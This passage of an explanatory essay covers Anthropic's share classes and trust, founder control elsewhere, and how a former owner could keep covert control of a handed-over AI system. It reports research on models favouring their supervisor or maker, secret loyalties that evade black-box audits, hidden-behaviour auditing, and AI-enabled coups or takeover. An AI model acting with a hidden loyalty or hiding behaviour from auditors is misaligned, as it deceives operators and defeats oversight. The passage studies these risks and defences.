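|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9 per cent of the general vote, between them |
| Class F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
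| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| Class E | Employees other than the seven | Only on certain limited matters |
| Class N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one |

The general vote fills three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, and the founders can win that vote by themselves. The trust elects the other four members. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as five independent people with no financial interest in the company, whose job is to help align its governance with its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

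Four seats out of seven is a thin majority, because if the three directors elected by the founders oppose the trust's wishes, all four of the others have to vote together. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, notes that one of those four seats carries an additional approval requirement. If the trustees cannot fill that seat entirely as they choose, they can freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority.

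Anthropic first announced in April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board, when Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joined. Kingston, a business ethics professor, went through the directors' names in a forum comment. Jay Kreps, another director appointed by the trust, left in May, which seemed to leave three directors from the trust and three elected by stockholders. Kingston also came to think Anthropic had probably reached its April majority by counting Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. If that is right, the trust's majority at the time included one of the executives it was meant to oversee. The prospectus has since fixed the number of seats the trust controls, but that number does not show how independent the directors in those seats are.

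The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. This protects trustees who displease management, because management cannot remove them by refusing to renew their terms. But the founders helped pick the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this might preserve the company's mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

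Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic went public. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, worried that the trust had lost its AI safety specialists and had not replaced them. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, writing that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who know less about the technology than management does are like the imaginary President Brook's successor, who usually follows good advice because she cannot check it.

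#### Could the trust be powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the listing, said that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that the company had not published the details. It argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. As late as June 2026, Fortune described an investor supermajority's power to end the arrangement as the main difference between Anthropic's structure and OpenAI's.

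Anthropic's prospectus partly shows who controls the company by publishing who holds which votes. Big outside investors now matter much less, since Amazon, with 14.6 per cent of the stock, and Google, with 13.4 per cent, hold shares with no general vote. Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure would be very difficult because several parties would have to agree. According to Mowshowitz, though, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. A similar alliance defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 by threatening a walkout, but at Anthropic it would have a legal route and would not need that threat.

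Suppose Anthropic's trustees believe that a new model is too dangerous to release, and management wants to release it. The company's filing expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They could advise against the release and ask the four directors they elected to stop it. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could order a delay or find another chief executive. The staff would then have to go along with it. The model could be released before all this was done.

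The board might not even get to make the initial decision. Frazier had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that a decision to release a dangerous model must go to the directors. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee makes directors more likely to hear about the problem, but its existence doesn't establish who makes the final decision.

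The trust has elected directors, but nobody has publicly reported a case of it acting against management, either by removing a director or by forcing a change of course. This may be because the trustees and the founders agree, which would be unsurprising since the founders helped choose the first trustees. If so, the trust's strength will remain unknown until they disagree.

In a real dispute, the trust would face financial pressure, because directors who wanted to delay a profitable model would have to consider how Anthropic would pay its bills. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing, fell due in the twelve months after September 2026. Several suppliers are also shareholders. Their shares have no general vote, but their contracts set the conditions on which Anthropic can draw financing. Zinner adds that having these rights does not show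 that anyone has used them to pressure the company.

Anthropic tells investors that it may put its public purpose first and delay or give up opportunities at their expense. Its founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. These promises are somewhat costly, but outside experts interviewed for Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes expensive.

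### How long the founders' votes last

Four of Anthropic's seven founders are enough to decide how the group votes its 50.1 per cent share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If there is no majority, the share follows the vote of ordinary shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If the same majority rule still applied to a group of three, two people could control the company's general vote.

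Anthropic answers the charge that the seven have too much power by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It openly warned buyers of ordinary shares that they generally could not affect the outcome of a vote or the election of directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report on the filing, adds that Anthropic used an exemption in the stock exchange's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating committee. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters.

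Anthropic's arrangement involves little deception under a strict reading of the definition of a sham. The company has disclosed that its founders control the general vote, that the trust controls most board seats, and that the trust has no authority over strategy. As in Lee Kuan Yew's case, outsiders cannot tell from the disclosure whether the person with the written right could use it against the person with greater standing.

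The founders' share will also end, unlike the trust's, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once most of the founders have gone. The transfer would be gradual and follow a published rule, but it could take decades.

Special voting shares like these are common. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders who give up the job but keep the votes are a closer comparison with retired rulers than founders who openly use such shares to stay in charge.

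### Founders who left the job and kept the votes

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, stepped down as chief executive and president of its parent company, Alphabet, in December 2019. Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, became chief executive of Alphabet as well. Page and Brin stayed on the board and kept shares that carry ten votes each, which gave them a little over half of all votes between them. Together they can elect every director, and the directors can dismiss Pichai. This gives them stronger control over appointments than Vladimir Putin had as prime minister, because nobody at Alphabet has the legal power to dismiss them as shareholders.

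Page and Brin have used some of their influence on Google's AI work. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that, after ChatGPT appeared, Pichai had asked them to meetings about Google's response, where they reviewed its strategy and approved plans to put chatbot features into search. Brin went back to regular work on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. In February 2025 the newspaper reported a memo in which he urged the Gemini staff to come to the office every weekday and said 60 hours a week was the best amount to work.

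A retired founder who tells Pichai's employees when to come to work plainly has influence. But Pichai invited the founders in and seems to have wanted the same things, so this doesn't show what would happen if they disagreed. The voting shares do show that, up to a point, because Pichai would lose if Page and Brin agreed with each other and were determined. The founders never hid this power. Their 2019 letter said they would stay actively involved as directors, shareholders and co-founders, and Alphabet publishes their voting power every year.

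Zhang Yiming's position at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, is harder to judge. He announced in May 2021 that he would hand the chief executive post to Liang Rubo, a co-founder and university friend, and he gave up the chairmanship later that year. He said he was not an ideal manager and wanted time to think about long-term strategy. Press reports have since said that his shares carry more than half the votes, and that he has become more involved in the company's AI strategy and in recruiting its researchers.

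ByteDance stresses that its founder, Zhang Yiming, owns only about a fifth of the company and that outside investors own most of it. But control depends on votes, which can be divided differently from ownership, and ByteDance is private, so it does not have to publish a prospectus showing who holds them. If the reports of Zhang's voting control are right, he can dismiss his successor and could probably take the job back. His public account of his departure was incomplete but not false, since he did say he would keep thinking about strategy.

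| Company | Who can choose most directors | Does a founder run it? | A known quarrel that tested the written powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's board | Yes | November 2023, under the earlier structure |
| Anthropic | The trust, with an added condition on one seat | Yes | None reported |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | No | None reported |
| ByteDance | Reportedly Zhang | Liang, a co-founder | None reported |

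Unlike Alphabet and ByteDance, OpenAI and Anthropic have formal rules that allow their chief executives to be removed against the founders' wishes. Their formal safeguards are therefore stronger, but whether they work also matters more, because people may worry less about a company they think somebody is watching.

### A right to inspect and a right to stop

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised to let outsiders examine their companies more closely. "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion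 to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic would not slow down by itself. Mowshowitz likewise reads its prospectus as accepting embedded evaluators but making the other steps depend on the whole industry.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The accord has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor would break a promise but face no legal penalty under the accord.

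Evaluators and auditors have a right to inspect models, tests and records. A right to stop would let them forbid a training run or a release, and the company would have to obey until a higher authority reversed the decision. Amodei and Altman promised access, so a company that admits an evaluator and then releases a model against the evaluator's advice has kept that promise.

| Body | Can it stop a release? | Who could remove or overrule it? |
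|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Not through access alone | The company, unless it signs that power away |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | The Foundation's board, which it belongs to |
| Anthropic's trust | Only by way of the directors it elects | The founders and employees together, if Mowshowitz is right |

Inspection can still matter a great deal to people who have the right to order a stop. In Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's model of authority, a formal right to decide changes the outcome only when both sides know enough to disagree. Suppose management understands an AI model's dangers in 90 per cent of cases, and the directors could find them out by themselves in 20 per cent. If the two chances are independent, both sides are informed in 18 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.2). If evaluators report directly to the directors and raise their chance to 60 per cent, both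 sides are informed in 54 per cent. In the other cases the directors mostly approve what management recommends.

This works only if the evaluators report to the directors, because reports to the chief executive would inform only him. At OpenAI, the reports could naturally go to the safety committee, which can halt a release. At Anthropic, they could go to the board's safety and risk committee and to the trustees, who now rely largely on what the company tells them.

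Inspectors can gain some power over a company if it needs their signature. A financial auditor cannot forbid a company to make a bad investment, but the law requires a listed company to publish audited accounts, so an auditor who refuses to sign causes it serious trouble with regulators and lenders. No comparable law in the United States requires an evaluator's signature before a company releases an AI model. A company could adopt a weaker version of this rule itself. Its charter could promise not to release a model until the evaluators had reported, and give the safety committee, not the chief executive, the power to waive the rule.

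Without a rule of that kind, an evaluator's main recourse is to go public by warning employees, customers and governments. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much a public letter can do. Whether an evaluator could give such warnings depends on his contract, especially on whether he may publish without the company's permission and whether the chief executive can end his access.

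## Handing over an AI system while keeping access or loyalty

A company that sells or gives away an AI system may still have access to it, even after a contract has transferred every legal right. The transfer is a sham if the company can still decide what the system does on important matters while telling the public that the new owner decides.

A modern AI system consists mainly of its weights, a very large file of numbers set during training. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run it. Control over the system has five parts, and a former owner might keep any of them.

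| What the former owner may keep | What it allows | What an outsider can check | What nobody can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Running the same system | Whether the new owner received the file that evaluators tested | That no other copy exists |
| The computers it runs on | Switching the system off, reading its traffic or replacing the file | Who owns the machines and who has administrator rights | That no hidden remote access remains |
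| The right to retrain or update it | Changing how the next version behaves | Who trained each version, and what the contract says | That the new owner could manage alone, until it tries |
| Accounts that instruct it | Giving it orders | The list of accounts and the log of instructions | That no account holder is acting for the former owner |
| What it was trained to favour | Getting help from the system without asking | Its average behaviour over many tests | That no rare situation brings out a bias |

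An office has one holder at a time, but a company that hands over an AI system's weights still has them unless it deletes them. The buyer can confirm that the right file has arrived by calculating its fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, but no such test can rule out a second copy. The seller can swear that it kept none, open its storage logs and accept a large penalty if the statement proves false. These promises give the buyer some assurance if a dishonest seller would expect an employee to reveal the copy.

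A secret copy of an AI system matters most when power comes from having something others lack, such as a model that can break into protected networks. The copy doesn't let the former owner overrule the new owner, because each has a separate system. Running a large model for many users also takes a lot of chips and electricity, which are harder to hide than a file.

### Who trains the next version

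In 2026 the US military argued that Anthropic had too much control over the Claude models it supplied for classified networks. The dispute raised the same questions as a handover, although Anthropic had never claimed to give up ownership. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Department of War excluded Claude from its supply chain, partly because Anthropic could alter the model's weights and safeguards. Anthropic replied in court that it could neither see nor shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). It also said that the Pentagon could test the models before deploying them.

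On 25 September a federal appeals court ruled for the department by two votes to one. Anthropic had claimed that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department could not use systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion.

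The procurement law in this case covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training restrictions into Claude as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the word covered only subversive or deceptive acts. In August a California court had set aside a similar designation under a narrower law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic meant well. Anthropic had also been open about its restrictions, so the ruling is not evidence that it would have turned Claude against the military.

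The new owner of an AI system has to accept updates or let the system fall behind, but accepting them lets the supplier decide how it will behave. A former owner who trains the next version is in effect choosing the new owner's staff, like a former leader who still makes government appointments. Observers therefore first need to find out who trains the updates.

TikTok's American business changed hands in a real transfer, but the old owner may still provide its updates. The United States had demanded that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, sell the American business or face a ban. In January 2026 ByteDance agreed to a joint venture with non-Chinese investors. Fortune (2026) reported that the venture would store American users' data on servers run by the software company Oracle and review the app's code. It would also use only American data to retrain the recommendation algorithm,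 the AI system that chooses which videos people see. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank critical of the deal, ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent of the venture and a place in its leadership, and the venture would license ByteDance's algorithm.

According to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*, Oracle can audit TikTok's algorithm but cannot change it alone or block updates that come from intellectual property ByteDance kept. This may be too pessimistic, since the full terms are not public. ByteDance did not hide its stake, so the open question is how much the new owners can refuse. The best evidence of their independence would be that the venture rejected an update ByteDance wanted and the app kept working without it.

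### Instructions and trained preferences

An AI system's operator usually gives it standing instructions (a system prompt) before users interact with it. Changing them takes minutes and can change whom the system favours. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), So and Imas asked eight models from eight companies whether a fictional firm should cut its investments. The chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was just above that target in some trials and just below it in others, where cutting research or marketing would secure the bonus.

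Two sentences in the system prompt stated whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every version also included an instruction to be objective. When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1 per cent of the budget, compared with 4.3 per cent for models that reported to the auditor. This gap of 3.8 points is modest and could be chance (p = 0.065, one-sided), though there is stronger evidence of a gap between the chief executive version and the other two combined. Three of the eight models did not significantly favour their boss.

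In a follow-up with four models, the bonus went either to the model's supervisor or to another executive. The extra cut was 12.2 points when the supervisor benefited and 4.2 points when the other executive did. Unlike a placeholder's loyalty to an old patron, this favouritism followed the current reporting line. A new owner who rewrites the instructions may therefore get a system that favours the new owner, but a former owner who can still edit them could quietly reverse that.

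Preferences from training are harder to remove because they are in the weights and transfer with them. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models play down scandals about the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories, using 25 ways of asking, and scored how favourable the answers were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers more gently than other companies. They found no evidence of this in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

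On a scale where 1 means a model is entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else, xAI's models scored 0.15. No usable model could get near 1, so the bias is larger than the score suggests, though still too small for a user to notice in conversation. Finke and Casper leave open whether the companies intended the bias, caused it by accident, or did not cause it at all. The effect on a buyer would be similar in each case. A newspaper that bought one of these models might end up with slightly more favourable coverage of the seller without anyone having planned it.

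### Secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes the deliberate version of this danger. People who seize a state have always needed the cooperation of many others, especially soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might need far less cooperation. One of the main risks the report describes is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve its official users but would act for someone else at a decisive moment.

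Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users being told. That actor, the principal, might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. "Loyalty" here describes the system's behaviour and does not imply feelings. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, in its summary of their research plan, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose. Under this stricter definition, an accidental bias towards a model's maker would not count.

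An AI system's loyalty could vary in how often it affects the system's behavior and how much the system decides for itself. At one extreme, the system would take one fixed action in one kind of situation. At the other, it would always be judging how to help its principal, which would make it much closer to a human placeholder, who has to work out what the patron wants.

Kwon and colleagues cite, as a warning sign, a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some sensitive political questions. Finke and Casper used one such story, in which Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's posts before answering about Israel and Gaza. This is weak evidence of a secret loyalty in the strict sense, since outsiders noticed it and nobody has shown that xAI intended it. Finke and Casper also cite a statement by xAI's head of engineering about an earlier system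 prompt change that made Grok refuse queries bringing up sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A new owner could have found that instruction by reading the prompt, but couldn't find a preference in the weights that way.

Kwon and colleagues are fairly optimistic about defending against secret loyalties because a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, which gives investigators something to look for. A handover makes the search even easier, since the former owner is the obvious suspect.

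### Auditing a system for something hidden

Researchers can measure how well auditors detect hidden behaviours by training a known one into a model and seeing whether the auditors find it. In 2025 Anthropic had teams of people audit a model with a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator and 56 test models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and did not readily admit to it.

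The investigator questioned a model at length and then wrote ten guesses about what it was hiding. A separate AI model judged whether any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model with each set of tools. With chat alone, the ten guesses included the true behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool had another AI model write many varied fragments of text, and the investigator studied how the suspect model continued them. This raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. The tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on some groups of models but was little better than chat on others.

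The investigator also had tools that read or altered a model's internal activity while it ran. Nobody can read a politician's mind in this way. Some of these tools helped with some models, but in these tests none worked as well as the best question-based tools. One, meant to push a model towards honest answers, lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

These rates probably overstate how well an auditor would do in a real handover. Every test model was hiding something, and the investigator knew it. An investigator told to find a secret in a system without one would presumably also write ten guesses, so the rates do not measure how often audits raise false alarms. The averages also include behaviours such as flattery, which appear in everyday conversation, whereas a loyalty may appear only when its principal's interests are at stake.

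Suppose, generously, that an audit never raises a false alarm and finds a hidden loyalty 58 per cent of the time. If the buyer initially sees a 10 per cent chance of a hidden loyalty, a clean result lowers that to about 4.5 per cent (0.042/0.942). If the audit uses chat alone, a clean result lowers it only to 6.7 per cent. A clean audit is therefore useful evidence, but it can't prove that the system has no hidden loyalty.

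An auditor who knows whom an AI system might be loyal to needs far fewer tests to detect that loyalty. Suppose the loyalty shows in one of every 10,000 ordinary requests. After 10,000 random tests, the auditor would still have a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and lowering that chance to 5 per cent would take about 30,000 tests. If the loyalty shows in one of every 100 requests that involve the former owner's interests, about 300 such tests would be enough to reach 5 per cent. These figures hold only if the auditor recognises the behaviour as disloyal and the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

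*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that a loyalty that shows only in narrow circumstances can get past auditors who can only question the model. A buyer should therefore ask for the training data as well as the weights, since the data might contain signs of what the seller trained the system to favour. An honest seller would lose little by handing over the data, apart from trade secrets, but a seller with something to hide would have a strong reason to refuse. Disclosure is therefore a fairly good sign of honesty, though the seller might have removed the incriminating parts first.

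### A placeholder without ambitions

Human placeholders often fail their patrons because they want power for themselves, as Lázaro Cárdenas did in Mexico. An AI system trained to favour its former owner might have no such wish. It would have no career to protect, no relatives to enrich and no reason to fear prison under the next government. It would also not need to guess which side other officials would join. If a ruler or company could rely on such a system, the most common way for a sham handover to collapse, the placeholder turning on the patron, would disappear.

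An AI system's loyalty might also last longer than a human successor's. The successor gains strength by appointing people, and the patron grows old, but a loyalty built into an AI system does not weaken with age. The same system can run in thousands of offices at once, so one hidden preference could influence every decision it handled. To get the same reach with people, a patron would have to place a loyal person in each office.

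The evidence suggests that training does not give an AI system's maker exactly what he wants, which weakens the case for the system as a perfectly loyal placeholder. In the experiment by So and Imas, models favoured their boss despite instructions to be objective, though the effect was not significant in three of the eight. A company that aimed for loyalty to one executive might get loyalty to whoever held his job, or to the company's reputation. The system could also stay faithful to opinions its principal had since given up, rather like ministers who obey a retired president's imagined wishes.

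Training could also make a system refuse to help a former owner overrule the lawful one. Anthropic trained Claude to decline certain tasks, and a government department with a large contract could not simply order it to comply. But the people who train a system decide what it refuses, and a seller planning a sham would be unlikely to include this safeguard. It is much stronger if the new owner or an independent body adds it after the transfer.

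Imprecise training could even cause the kind of rebellion that a patron hoped to avoid. An AI system capable of taking control of a government for someone might have picked up aims that nobody intended, and it would then be well placed to pursue them. This risk ought to deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one may not think about it, and the public could end up under a ruler that nobody chose.

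Software differs most from people in how it can be tested. Observers of Russia had to wait years to see Dmitry Medvedev and Vladimir Putin disagree in public, and they could watch each disagreement only once. The owner of an AI system can invent a disagreement. An auditor could tell the system that the former owner wants one supplier to win a contract and the new owner wants another, then swap the names and repeat the trial thousands of times. This is much the same method that So and Imas used when they changed who would receive the bonus. If the system consistently favoured the former owner, that would be direct evidence of whose side it takes when the two owners want different things, which is also what matters most about officials in a human handover.

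If the doubt remains, the new owner can, as a last resort, replace the system with one that the former owner never touched. No army will defend the old system, but an organisation that has built its daily work around it cannot drop it overnight, and the former owner knows this. When the Department of War ordered Claude out of its systems in March 2026, it allowed up to 180 days for the removal.
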